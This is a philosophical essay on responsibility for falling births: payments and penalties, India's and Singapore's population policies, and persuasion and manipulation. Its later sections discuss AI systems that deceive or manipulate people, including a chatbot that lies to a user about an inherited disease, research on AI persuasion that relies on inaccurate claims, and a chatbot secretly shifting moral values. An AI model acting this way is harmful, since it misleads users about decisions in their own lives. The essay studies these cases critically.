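Any one person's response to the payment may be hard to predict, but the company can predict the total very accurately. Suppose that a million people each have a 0.2 probability of staying childless without the offer and a 0.6 probability with it, and that they decide independently. The expected number of childless people rises from 200,000 to 600,000. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the actual number is likely to be from the expected one, is

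√(1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 490

The actual number will be within two standard deviations of the expected number about 95% of the time. The company can therefore be almost certain that 600,000 people, give or take about 1,000, will stay childless, without knowing what any one person will decide.

This near-certainty doesn't show that the choices weren't free. Some 400,000 people turn the offer down. The total was also just as predictable before the company did anything, at 200,000, give or take 800. If a predictable total meant that nobody was free, people wouldn't have been free before the offer either.

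Being able to predict a total also doesn't make someone responsible for it. An insurer may know fairly accurately how many drivers will crash next year without causing any of the crashes. But the company changed the number. It is responsible for about 400,000 of the 600,000, since the other 200,000 would have stayed childless anyway.

It may be impossible to tell which people belong to which group. If the offer never makes anyone more likely to have a child, about one in three of the people who stay childless would have done so anyway. Bazargan-Forward's second condition is satisfied only for the rest, but any individual could plausibly say that the money made no difference to her. This would be a problem for a court that wanted to compensate people individually, but it does little to help the company if the question is why 400,000 more people are childless.

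The size of the group also weakens an objection that Blomberg considers. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Marius Usher think you control an outcome only if it would still have followed from your act had circumstances been slightly different. Omar might have seen a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home, so Stringer's control over the killing looks fragile. Blomberg replies that foresight is what matters. He gives the example of a supremely intelligent being who can foresee exactly where a very delicate chain of events will lead and is responsible for the result.

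The company doesn't need any such powers. If one person changes her mind after a conversation with her sister, the total number of people who stay childless falls by one. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that an agent is responsible for a result only if their behaviour is its most robust cause among all earlier events. Each person's intention is probably the most robust cause of her own childlessness. But no individual's intention has much effect on the total, while the offer changes it by 400,000. Even on a theory meant to stop responsibility from passing through a free agent, the company seems responsible for the total.

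When the result is good, we readily credit the total effect of many people's choices to whoever changed their incentives. If a health ministry raises the tax on tobacco and 400,000 people give up smoking, the ministry will say that it has cut smoking, and few people will object that each smoker decided for themselves. The company can't easily accept that description of the ministry and reject a similar description of itself when births fall. It still sounds odd to call the total the company's *act*, since the company made an offer and hundreds of thousands of other people decided not to have children. In Blomberg's terms, the offer is the company's basic act, and the additional childlessness is a result for which it has non-basic responsibility.

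Real people watch their friends and copy them, so their choices aren't independent. Even a slight tendency to make the same choice makes the total much harder for the company to predict. If the correlation between any two people's choices is only 0.01, the margin of two standard deviations grows from about 1,000 to about 98,000. The company could then expect between about 500,000 and 700,000 childless people. Even the low end of that range is far above the 200,000 expected without the offer.

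Extinction is much harder to predict, because about thirty generations would have to keep accepting the payment. If each generation had a 10% chance of abandoning the scheme for good, the chance of it surviving all thirty would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. To be as confident of ending humanity as Stringer is of killing Mouzone, the company would need the chance of abandonment to stay below about 0.75% per generation. In 2030, it could be nearly certain of causing widespread childlessness and still think it very unlikely that the scheme would end humanity.

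How far this excuses the company depends on its aim. Du Bois-Pedain defends the legal saying that intended consequences are never too remote. Someone who acts to bring about a forbidden result already has a sufficient reason not to act, and can't complain of bad luck if an unlikely plan succeeds. A company that wanted humanity gone therefore couldn't excuse itself by saying that extinction was unlikely. A company that only wanted to relieve pressure on land could say this with some justification in 2030, but less and less as the scheme continued. At one birth per woman, about 7,600 people would be left by 2630, and whoever renewed the offer then would know that it was likely to end humanity.

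## Payments and penalties

The company that offers the payment can say that it only made people an offer. The government that imposes the penalty seems to have threatened them, and someone who stays childless under a serious threat hasn't made the kind of free choice that might relieve the government of responsibility. But both schemes attach money to the same decision, and a reward of 10,000 for staying childless can be hard to distinguish from a fine of 10,000 for having a child.

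### Offers, threats and baselines

Philosophers usually distinguish offers from threats by asking whether a proposal leaves people better or worse off than some baseline. Robert Nozick framed this debate in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, he held roughly that you coerce people if you try to stop them from doing something by credibly saying you will make it less attractive, and they give it up partly for that reason.

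Offers and threats have the same structure. If you keep your money, a robber will hurt you and a travel agent will give you no holiday. We can tell offers and threats apart by comparing the result you like less with what would normally happen. People who keep their money don't normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. They don't normally get free holidays either, so the travel agent is making an offer. By this method, the payment is an offer because people who turn it down keep everything they had, and the penalty is a threat because parents lose money they would otherwise have kept.

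But "normally" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. If the slave refuses, he is no worse off than usual, so the proposal looks like an offer. But it is plainly a threat when compared with how anyone should be treated. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the person prefers. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

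Alan Wertheimer, who wrote the standard modern book on coercion, used a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if it would make people worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights. It coerces them only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. If the penalty violates parents' rights, it doesn't coerce a surgeon who could pay it and still live well, but it probably does coerce a cleaner who couldn't both pay it and feed the child. If the government was entitled to impose it, Wertheimer's test implies that it coerces neither of them, which is awkward because the cleaner's options are just as limited in both cases.

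The two baselines can also give different answers as a scheme ages. After the payment has run for a century, everyone has grown up expecting the income, and a woman who has a child loses it. Judged against what she expected, the company is now threatening her, although it hasn't changed its terms. The answer under a moral baseline stays the same, provided that nobody has become entitled to the company's money.

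Some philosophers think that offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island and stops anyone from building a boat to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion lies in stopping the boats, so the dispute may be mostly about words. Either way, the company couldn't defend the payment as a mere offer if it had first made people poor and blocked their other ways of earning a living. If they were poor for other reasons, Zimmerman would say that the company might be exploiting them, but not coercing them.

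### The same money by two routes

Suppose a government pays people to stay childless and funds the payments by taxing everyone equally. In a population of 100, half of them parents, paying 10,000 to each of the 50 childless people costs 500,000, or 5,000 in tax per person. The childless end up 5,000 better off and the parents 5,000 worse off.

Now suppose it fines each of the 50 parents 10,000 and shares the money equally among everyone, so that each person receives 5,000. The childless are again 5,000 up. The parents have paid 10,000 and got 5,000 back, so they are again 5,000 down.

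For any number *k* of childless people among the 100, each childless person gains 10,000 − 100*k* and each parent loses 100*k*, whichever scheme the government uses.

| Childless people out of 100 | Change for each childless person | Change for each parent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +9,000 | −1,000 |
| 50 | +5,000 | −5,000 |
| 90 | +1,000 | −9,000 |
| 99 | +100 | −9,900 |
| 100 | 0 | no parents left |

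The tax-funded payment therefore becomes more like a fine as more people stay childless. When 99 people have stayed childless, each gains only 100, and the one remaining parent loses 9,900. If everyone stays childless, each person pays 10,000 in tax and receives 10,000, so nobody gains anything, but anyone who had a child would still lose 9,900. A government couldn't defend this result by saying that people got what they preferred, since many of them might have preferred no scheme at all.

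Some differences between the payment and the fine remain. A parent with no savings may have to pay 10,000 before she receives her 5,000, and if she can't, she may end up in court because she had a child. A fine also suggests that she has done something wrong. These are real objections, but a government could address the practical ones by collecting only the net amount, and the suggestion of wrongdoing by renaming the scheme. Renaming a fine seems unlikely to make much difference to whether a government had ended humanity.

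The source of the money matters more. The payment is easier to defend when a company funds it than when a government does, even if both offer people the same terms. The company in the payment case spends its own money, so parents aren't taxed to pay for their neighbours' childlessness. Parents might still lose indirectly if those neighbours used the extra income to bid up rents, but that is quite different from being taxed.

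### From wider choice to coercion

Hickey, Rieder and Earl (2016), in *Population Engineering and the Fight against Climate Change*, argue that governments should try to lower birth rates to limit climate change. They arrange population policies by how likely they are to become coercive. Schooling, health care and contraception widen people's choices and carry the least risk. Campaigns that try to change how many children people want come next, followed by incentives, which change what having children costs. Forced sterilisation and forced abortion are at the far end. They reject these two and defend versions of all the other policies.

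Both the payment and the penalty count as incentives on this scale. Hickey and colleagues don't think we can tell whether an incentive is coercive or justified from whether it is positive or negative. They follow the bioethicist Robert Veatch, who held that a positive incentive makes us better off than we *believe* we are entitled to be, and a negative one makes us worse off. People can be wrong about what they are entitled to.

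Their own proposal is "carrots for the poor, sticks for the rich". A flat fine may ruin a poor family and take money from its children, while a rich family hardly notices it. So they suggest, for example, a tax on each additional child that rises with the parents' income. The proposal deals sensibly with the cleaner's problem, but it directs payments to the people who will find them hardest to refuse.

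An *undue inducement* is a benefit so large that it overwhelms someone's judgment even though nobody has threatened them. Many people oppose large payments to living organ donors because they consider them undue inducements. An income for life is also a very large benefit, so the same objection could be made to it. Hickey and colleagues give three replies to this objection that the company might use.

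Defenders of paying people not to have children argue that people's wishes about children were never free of influence. Most societies praise parenthood and many subsidise it, so such a payment may only restore the balance. This is a reasonable point about a modest payment, but it doesn't show that much stronger pressure against having children leaves anyone freer.

They also say that an inducement is most clearly undue when it leads people to act against their own interests. They cite research suggesting that having children generally lowers people's quality of life or makes no difference to it. But we can infer little from an average about a woman who has wanted children since childhood and decides not to have them because she is behind with the rent.

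Their last reply is that autonomy isn't the only thing that matters, and that preventing dangerous climate change can justify some loss of it. The company would need a comparably good reason. Relieving a severe shortage of land and energy might be one, but that would justify only a smaller population, and the company's offer has no stopping point.

### Sterilisation payments and pressure in India

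India began paying people to be sterilised in the 1950s. The money was officially compensation for lost wages and inconvenience (Gulhati 1977, *India's Population Policy*). In 1968 a man received between 10 and 30 rupees for a vasectomy, depending on the state. Mass vasectomy camps at Ernakulam in Kerala later paid 86 rupees and then 114. Gulhati thought such sums were too large to count as compensation when paid to poor households. In one set of figures, the poorest rural households spent no more than 11 rupees a person each month, so 114 rupees would have kept a family of five for about two months. The comparison is rough because prices may have changed between the dates of the two figures.

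The government knew that the payments worked particularly well among the poor. The health minister, Karan Singh, said so when he announced higher payments in April 1976. *Population Policy Statement by Dr. Karan Singh* set them at 150 rupees for people with two children or fewer, 100 for those with three and 70 for those with four or more. He also ruled out a national law on compulsory sterilisation "at least for the time being", because much of the country lacked the doctors and administrators to carry it out.

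India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency in June 1975 and suspended many civil liberties. *National Population Policy*, an Indian university course from NPTEL, reports 942,000 sterilisations in 1973–74, about 2.7 million in 1975–76 and nearly 8.3 million in 1976–77. Higher payments can't explain most of this rise. *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur, 2021) describes how officials gave public employees quotas of people to bring in for sterilisation. In Uttar Pradesh, more than 24,000 health workers went unpaid in June 1976 because they had missed their quotas. Some people had to show a sterilisation certificate to get subsidised food, irrigation or public health care.

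Sur summarises a survey from the time that asked sterilised people in four states why they had had the operation. About 72% named the influence of government officials, 19% said they had decided for themselves, and the other 9% said they had followed friends or relatives. Nobody said they had done it for the money, although everyone received some. Gulhati, however, thought cash had played a part in the earlier camps, especially for the very poor. Both could be right. A man who has to feed his family may accept 114 rupees for an operation, but the money hardly matters if he will lose his ration card by refusing.

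Ration cards show why the baseline matters. The certificate rule threatened to take away cheap food that people already relied on and had a good claim to, though an official could have described it as an offer of cheap food to anyone who had the operation. Many also had no proper chance to consent, because health workers told some of them that doctors could reverse the operation later. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) reports that nobody performed reversals at the time.

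The quotas made this worse. Hickey and colleagues warn against paying or punishing intermediaries, because a clerk who will lose his wages unless he finds ten people has a strong reason to ignore refusals. The company offering the payment could create the same problem if it hired recruiters on commission, even though its own offer threatened nobody.

The official inquiry recorded 1,778 complaints of deaths connected with sterilisation. Singh and Vincent find that murders rose by about 17% in the districts where the campaign was most intense, relative to other districts, and that the increase lasted for decades, but they find no evidence that the campaign reduced fertility. One possible reason is that officials short of volunteers sterilised people who had already finished having children. In a 1968–69 survey in Uttar Pradesh cited by Gulhati, 62% of the men who had vasectomies had a wife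 aged 38 or over, at least five children, or both. If that was still common in 1976, millions of operations may have prevented relatively few births. A shaper can therefore do terrible things to people in order to reduce births without bringing humanity's end any closer.

### Singapore's disincentives for larger families

Singapore's government set up a family planning board in 1966 and began a campaign called "Stop at Two" in 1972. It backed the campaign with measures that made a large family more expensive. Mothership (2018), a Singaporean news site, lists several. The government limited income tax relief to the first three children and limited paid maternity leave to the first two births. It also raised the fees for giving birth in public hospitals and moved larger families down the waiting list for public housing.

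Whether these were threats depends on what parents were entitled to. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Singapore's government could say the same about tax relief and maternity leave, if it was free to set these benefits as it liked. The argument works less well for housing, because a family that depends on the state for a home can't easily find one elsewhere. A longer wait for housing also affects the children, who didn't choose the size of their family.

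One of the measures looks more like an offer. Singapore's government waived the fees for a fourth child's birth if either parent had been sterilised. A couple who could afford the fees could ignore the waiver, but a couple who couldn't had a strong reason to accept it. The waiver was valuable to them partly because the government had raised the fees. This resembles Zimmerman's island, though Singapore didn't stop anyone from leaving, and the pressure was far milder than that of losing a ration card.

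Singapore told people openly what a third or fourth child would cost them, so their consent was much better informed than that of many people in India. But Hickey and colleagues note that the measures put significant financial pressure on poor mothers and their children and left the rich relatively unaffected. A poor mother could therefore understand the scheme fully and still have little real choice about it.

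The programme also seems to have worked. The board aimed to bring births down to replacement level, and according to the Singapore Women's Hall of Fame's *Our Perplexing Population Problem*, the campaign had the desired effect by 1975. It is hard to know how much of the fall was due to the disincentives. Organised family planning in Singapore dates from 1949 (Kee 2022, *The Early Days of Family Planning in Singapore*), and the government legalised abortion in 1970, so some of the fall probably came from people being able to avoid births they didn't want.

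### If governments may pay for births

Many governments pay people to have children, and few critics call this an attack on freedom. In May 2026 the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India, announced payments of 30,000 rupees for a third child and 40,000 for a fourth, according to 凤凰网's *未富先老，印度人口危机来了* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The state's fertility had fallen from 3.0 children per woman in 1993 to 1.5. If a government may pay people to have children, it is hard to see why a company should not be allowed to pay them not to.

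The tax example makes this objection stronger. A benefit of 10,000 for each parent, funded by everyone, has the same effect as fining the childless 10,000 and sharing out the money. If a tax-funded payment for childlessness is a disguised penalty, so are many family policies. Hickey and colleagues similarly argue that people who object to incentives against births because they limit freedom should also be concerned about incentives in favour of births.

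One reply is that the two kinds of payment have different aims. Child benefit often pays for food and clothes for children who already exist, whereas a payment for childlessness helps no child. But this reply doesn't apply to a bonus meant to increase the number of births. Vasudevan (2026), in *Why South India Wants More Babies*, explains that southern states are acting partly because a smaller population could mean fewer seats in Parliament, and that aim is no nobler than saving land and energy. If the company wants humanity gone, its aim is a reason to condemn it, but not a general reason to treat payments for not having children as worse than payments for having them.

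A better reply appeals to scale. An income for life puts far more pressure on people than a single bonus of 30,000 rupees, and the company offers it to everyone. But large payments for more births can also be a problem. If a company paid every couple enough to have four children, each generation would be about twice as large as the last, and eight billion people would become more than eight trillion after ten generations. People would run out of food long before that. So the objection is to very large payments with no limit, whether they encourage or discourage births. A city that paid people to have two children instead of four would be doing something quite different from the company, although both would be paying for fewer births.

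The remaining reply is that we can't undo extinction. For individuals, both kinds of payment can have irreversible effects. A woman who took the income at 25 can't change her mind and have a child at 60, and a woman who had a fourth child for the bonus can't reverse that either. For humanity as a whole, the two differ. Later generations can respond to having too many people by having fewer children, though many may suffer in the meantime, but they can respond to having too few only while enough people are left to have more. On an equivalence view, irreversibility adds nothing to the case against the payment, provided that the last people live well. On a further-loss view, it is the strongest reason for treating the two kinds of payment differently.

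Real programmes against births have been fairly easy to stop. India's new government reversed the coercive policy in 1977. Singapore started discouraging births in 1966 and by 1987 was encouraging everyone to have children, according to Demography Subwiki's *Family policy in Singapore*. But changing a policy doesn't always change how many children people have, and Vasudevan expects the trend in southern India to be difficult to reverse.

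The company could answer much of this objection by agreeing in advance to stop. If births fell to one per woman and the offer ended once the population reached two billion, the offer would run for roughly a century, because the larger generations born before it would take decades to die out. This plan would still be risky, because people used to small families might not go back to having two children each. Even without such a limit, later directors would have centuries in which they could end the scheme, so a director who votes for it in 2030 hasn't done anything irreversible. That director would have much less of an excuse after putting the money into an automatic fund that nobody could close.

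## Attractive substitutes, persuasion and manipulation

A payment or a penalty changes what people must give up to have a child. An argument or an attractive substitute instead changes what they believe or want. It is harder to say when this is wrong, because outside influences shape everyone's wishes about family life.

Four hypothetical women each decide not to have a child. Ana reads a philosopher's case against having children, thinks about it for a year and agrees. Beatriz moves to a city where many of her friends are happy without children, which she hadn't known was possible. Carla spends her evenings with an AI companion, a program that acts as a friend or partner, and loses interest in finding a husband. Dora tells a chatbot that her mother died young of a disease, and it falsely replies that she has probably inherited it and would leave her child an orphan. None of them was fined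 or paid, but Dora has an obvious complaint, while Ana and Beatriz don't and Carla's case is less clear.

### What counts as manipulation

On one common view, manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as a subliminal message might. This view leaves out most lies, because a liar relies on the victim to reason sensibly from false information. Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet. The chatbot that frightens Dora fits this description if it knows the disease doesn't run in families. Other philosophers see manipulation as pressure too mild to be coercion, such as nagging or sulking.

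An influence is manipulative, on a definition that covers the clear cases, if whoever exerts it intends it to work whether or not people have good reason to respond. Lies, appeals to private fears and products designed to be hard to put down all count. Sound arguments don't, and neither do ordinary payments, since money is a reason to respond.

The definition is debatable in borderline cases. Suppose an AI system gives people only sound arguments, but would have switched to lies if lies had worked better. Moti Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that people can manipulate others even while giving them good reasons. It seems better to say that this system hasn't manipulated anyone yet, but nobody should trust it.

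### A superintelligence that convinces everyone

Suppose a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, convinces everyone of David Benatar's view that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar argues from an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. For people who exist, pleasure is good and pain is bad. If someone never exists, the absence of their pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of their pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Existing therefore has a drawback, while never existing has none. Once persuaded, everyone stops having children, and humanity dies out within about 120 years.

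If the system used good arguments and pressured no one, and the last people don't suffer, only a further-loss view gives a reason to object to the outcome, as in the payment case.

Much depends on how the system convinces people. Benatar set out the asymmetry in a book in 2006, and most philosophers still reject his conclusion. One objection is that if a missing pleasure isn't bad when nobody misses it, it's unclear why a missing pain should be good when nobody feels relieved. A superintelligence might have a good answer. But people with different religions and temperaments rarely agree about moral questions. If nearly all of them agreed on this one within a few years, that would be some evidence that the system's methods persuade people whether or not the argument is sound. It wouldn't be proof, because sound arguments can also produce wide agreement, as they do in arithmetic.

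The system would have to convince almost everybody and keep doing so, because even a very successful round of persuasion would leave behind the people best at resisting it. Suppose it fails with 1% of people, about 80 million, and the women among them have three children each. If their descendants do the same, this population would grow by half each generation and reach eight billion after about 11 generations, or roughly 340 years.

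### How far conversational AI changes minds

AI systems can already out-persuade expert humans in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after an exchange of messages that typically lasted 14 minutes. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

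At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI system would therefore have to keep talking to people to change how they live. As a rough illustration, suppose the effects of separate conversations add up, and each fades at a steady rate to 15% of its original size after ten months. One conversation every ten months would never shift opinion more than about 15 points from where it started, while one a month would in theory shift it more than 70 points. Real effects probably don't add up so neatly, but many people talk to chatbots far more often than once a month.

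Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested which features of a conversation with an AI system make it persuasive. Earlier experiments had found that such conversations made people noticeably less confident in conspiracy theories they believed. The researchers repeated the procedure in two experiments with 2,193 American adults, changing one feature at a time. People's beliefs still weakened when the researchers warned them that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced the conversation with a single message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or argument. Most of the altered versions had about 130 participants each, enough to detect a drop of roughly half in the effect but not to rule out a smaller one.

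Moral opinions may shift too. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then secretly tried to persuade each person that acts they had rated above the midpoint of a nine-point scale were less immoral, and that those they had rated below it were more immoral. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings of the acts it had defended fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and were 6.81 when they returned. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate the same acts again, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed non-moral matters, which suggests but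 doesn't prove that they hadn't noticed its aim.

None of these experiments tested whether AI can talk people out of having children. Someone's opinion of a manager they have never met is probably easier to change than a wish for a family. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI can change what people do, by giving them a £1 bonus and letting them donate any of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later, whereas staying childless means making the same decision for twenty years or more.

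### Whether listeners can still judge the reasons

The results from Costello and colleagues seem encouraging for the honest version of the argument, because they suggest that AI systems persuade mainly by giving people relevant evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are more worrying. Their AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, more than two a minute, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false (a correlation of 0.05). In a short conversation, then, people seem to respond to false evidence as readily as to true evidence.

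The manipulative version of the argument might therefore look very like the honest one. A system trying to mislead people would probably do better by inventing statistics than by relying on their private fears. It could also mislead them without saying anything false, for example by telling a nervous woman every true story it could find about dangerous births and none about easy ones.

A listener doesn't need to be as clever as a persuasive system to judge its claims, just as checking a completed crossword is much easier than solving it. People can look up, for example, whether parents are less happy than other adults. A premise like Benatar's is harder to check, because listeners can only ask themselves whether a missing pleasure matters, and the system may be able to predict which examples, in which order, will lead them to the answer it is arguing for.

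Time helps people judge a persuader's case. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A couple can take years to decide about children, and if the system publishes its case, critics have decades to reply. Their replies protect people only if the critics don't depend on the same system for their information. An honest persuader could make itself much easier to judge by giving its sources, stating the best objections and encouraging people to consult someone else. If a system avoids all of this, its listeners have good reason to be suspicious even when they can't find a mistake.

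### Television and family size

The best evidence that changing what people see can reduce births comes from Brazilian soap operas. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) examines the spread of Rede Globo, the network that produced most of them. Brazil's fertility fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, and families on Globo's soaps were smaller still. In a sample of 115 of them, 72% of the main female characters under 50 had no children and 21% had one.

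Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so the researchers could compare births in places that already had it with births in places that didn't. The signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about half a percentage point, or roughly 5% of the average. The effect was strongest among poorer women and those in the middle or later part of their childbearing years. Parents in areas with the signal were also more likely to name children after soap characters, which suggests that the programmes themselves had an effect, beyond that of having a television.

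The evidence is weaker for *16 and Pregnant*, an American reality series that began in 2009 and showed the difficulties of teenage mothers. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, compared parts of the country where its channel, MTV, had been more and less popular beforehand, and concluded that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3% over the next year and a half. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, found that this result disappeared once they allowed for different trends in areas with different ethnic mixes or unemployment rates. The same method also detected an "effect" long before the series began. The series may still have had some influence, but it started everywhere at once, so researchers can't compare areas that received it earlier and later, as they did in Brazil.

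An effect of 5% is large for a soap opera but tiny as a threat to humanity. If births were exactly at replacement level and then fell permanently by 5%, a population of eight billion would take about 13,000 years to die out. The Brazilian effect also doesn't look like manipulation, because viewers saw a way of living that they could adopt or ignore, much as Beatriz did when she moved to the city.

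### AI companions and births

Many people have tried talking to an AI system socially. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview-based study of young adults, cites a survey in which 71% of adults, and 79.5% of those aged 18 to 24, had some experience with AI companions or chatbots. That category is too broad to show how many have anything like a relationship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Common Sense Media estimate that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

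It is much less clear whether companions replace human partners. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. About 17 posts (1.1%) explicitly described replacing human relationships with an AI companion, while 4.1% came from people whose human partners knew about the companion. In 72%, the writer was single or didn't mention a partner, but those posts can't show whether the companion kept anyone single. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in AI romances, found that the same system can intensify users' existing emotions, with good, neutral or bad results for different people. A companion might therefore make one lonely person more withdrawn and give another the confidence to go on a date.

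None of these studies measured births, and Knox and colleagues present the harms they discuss mostly as hypotheses for others to test. So nobody can yet estimate the substitute's effect on births, as La Ferrara and colleagues did for soap operas. Researchers could come closer to an estimate if a company released a companion in some regions a few years before others. If it launches everywhere on the same day, they will face the same difficulty as with *16 and Pregnant*.

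### How a manipulator's intentions affect blame

If somebody steers a choice, the chooser may seem less free and less responsible. The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses this idea in a famous argument about free will. Buckareff sets out and criticises the argument in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. It has four versions of a case in which Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish just before he decides. In the second, they programmed him when they created him. In the third, a strict upbringing made him selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine every decision. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible in the first version and that none of the later changes makes him responsible.

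If Pereboom is right, nobody is responsible for anything in a world like that, so a shaper couldn't use other people's free choices as an excuse but wouldn't be to blame either. Buckareff replies that the button is a special case because the neuroscientists can guarantee the result, so the decision isn't Plum's own intentional act. Whether or not this reply works, it doesn't extend to persuasion, since even the chatbot that lied to Dora had to leave the decision to her.

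Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which features of manipulation make people excuse the person manipulated. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 people. In one of their stories, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee, and the businessman jumps up and knocks over a table, killing a man called Cedric. In one version the tourist drops a nut, knowing that the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded, and in another the tourist drops a pill that makes the businessman want to kill. The figures below come from the last two experiments, cover this and five similar stories, and combine ratings of responsibility, free will, blame and causation on a scale from 1 to 7.

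| What the first person does | Second person wants the death: first / second person's rating | Second person only foresees it: first / second person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the surroundings, foreseeing the death (experiment 6) | 5.13 / 5.44 | 5.74 / 3.59 |
| Changes the surroundings, wanting the death (experiment 6) | 6.11 / 4.87 | 6.30 / 3.74 |
| Changes the surroundings, wanting the death (experiment 7) | 5.90 / 5.42 | 6.10 / 3.56 |
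| Bypasses the second person's reasoning, wanting the death (experiment 7) | 6.50 / 3.63 | 6.50 / 3.22 |

Bypassing someone's reasoning had by far the largest effect. When the second person wanted the death, a drug or similar method lowered the second person's rating from 5.42 to 3.63, and their free will rating from 5.23 to 2.78. The first person's wish for the death had a smaller effect, lowering the second person's rating from 5.44 to 4.87 in experiment 6. That result looks unreliable, because the same kind of story produced a rating of 5.42 in experiment 7. In an earlier experiment, whether the first person merely foresaw what the second would do made no significant difference.

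In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw found clearer evidence that a hidden intention affects blame. In their main story, a government destroys its country's food stores, and hungry workers raid a village and kill people. Average agreement that the workers deserved blame was 5.32 when the government had caused the shortage by accident and 4.35 when it had planned the raid. In a second study, blame for the workers was slightly lower when they attacked the village the government intended than when they attacked a different one (3.89 against 4.27).

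Phillips and Shaw considered whether people had a fixed amount of blame to share out, so that blaming the government more meant blaming the workers less. The second study counts against this, because people blamed the government almost equally in both versions. Further studies suggested that people excused the workers because they saw the government as having *made* them attack, even though they didn't think the food shortage itself had more influence when it was deliberate.

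These experiments give some support to holding the shaper responsible. People gave the first person high ratings whenever that person wanted the death, even though someone else's decision came in between. This agrees with Blomberg's view that one person's free choice needn't reduce another's blame. The experiments give less support to the idea that the shaper's secret aims excuse the people in the middle. The workers are equally hungry whether or not the government planned the raid, so it's hard to see how a plan they know nothing about could make them less free.

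All these stories also involve killings, while people who stay childless normally do nothing wrong and don't intend humanity to end. The closest cases are in the right-hand column of the table, where the second person doesn't want the death. The second person's rating was low in all of them, and neither the first person's aim nor the use of bypassing changed it significantly. This suggests that people would hold the shaper responsible without assigning any less responsibility to those who stayed childless.

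### Two arguments and two substitutes

An AI system that makes the honest argument still helps to bring about the fall in births. Most things it could have told people would have left births as they were, so by Bennett's test its conduct is positively relevant to the fall. But the system has a strong justification, because people deserve to hear good reasons that bear on their own lives. If the argument is sound, it may also show that the fall is not a loss and so needs no justification.

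The system's position is worse if it is sincere but mistaken. Benatar could publish his book knowing that hundreds of critics would answer it and that most readers would still have children. A system that expects to convince nearly everyone can't rely on this. It should be much more careful than an ordinary author, and it would be reckless to end humanity based on a premise that nobody else had been able to examine properly.

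In the manipulative version, people's decisions don't protect the system from responsibility, because the decisions aren't informed. Dora gives up having a child she wanted because she believes something untrue, like the swimmer who enters the water because of a friend's false promise. Her complaint holds even on an equivalence view, because she is alive and can be harmed.

The substitute is easiest to defend if its developers tell users honestly what it does and want only to please them. Carla may enjoy her evenings with her companion more than she would have enjoyed marriage. But Knox and colleagues point out that a product can serve what someone wants now at the expense of what they want on reflection, like a cigarette offered to a smoker who is trying to quit. Carla might enjoy talking to it every night and still wish, when she thinks about it, that she were looking for a husband.

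Knox and colleagues also judge harm by two comparisons, one with a world without the companion and one with a world where its developers had designed it more responsibly. If the companion sulks whenever Carla has a date, then under the second comparison the developers can't excuse this by showing that she is happier than she would be with no companion, because they could have sold her one that wished her luck.

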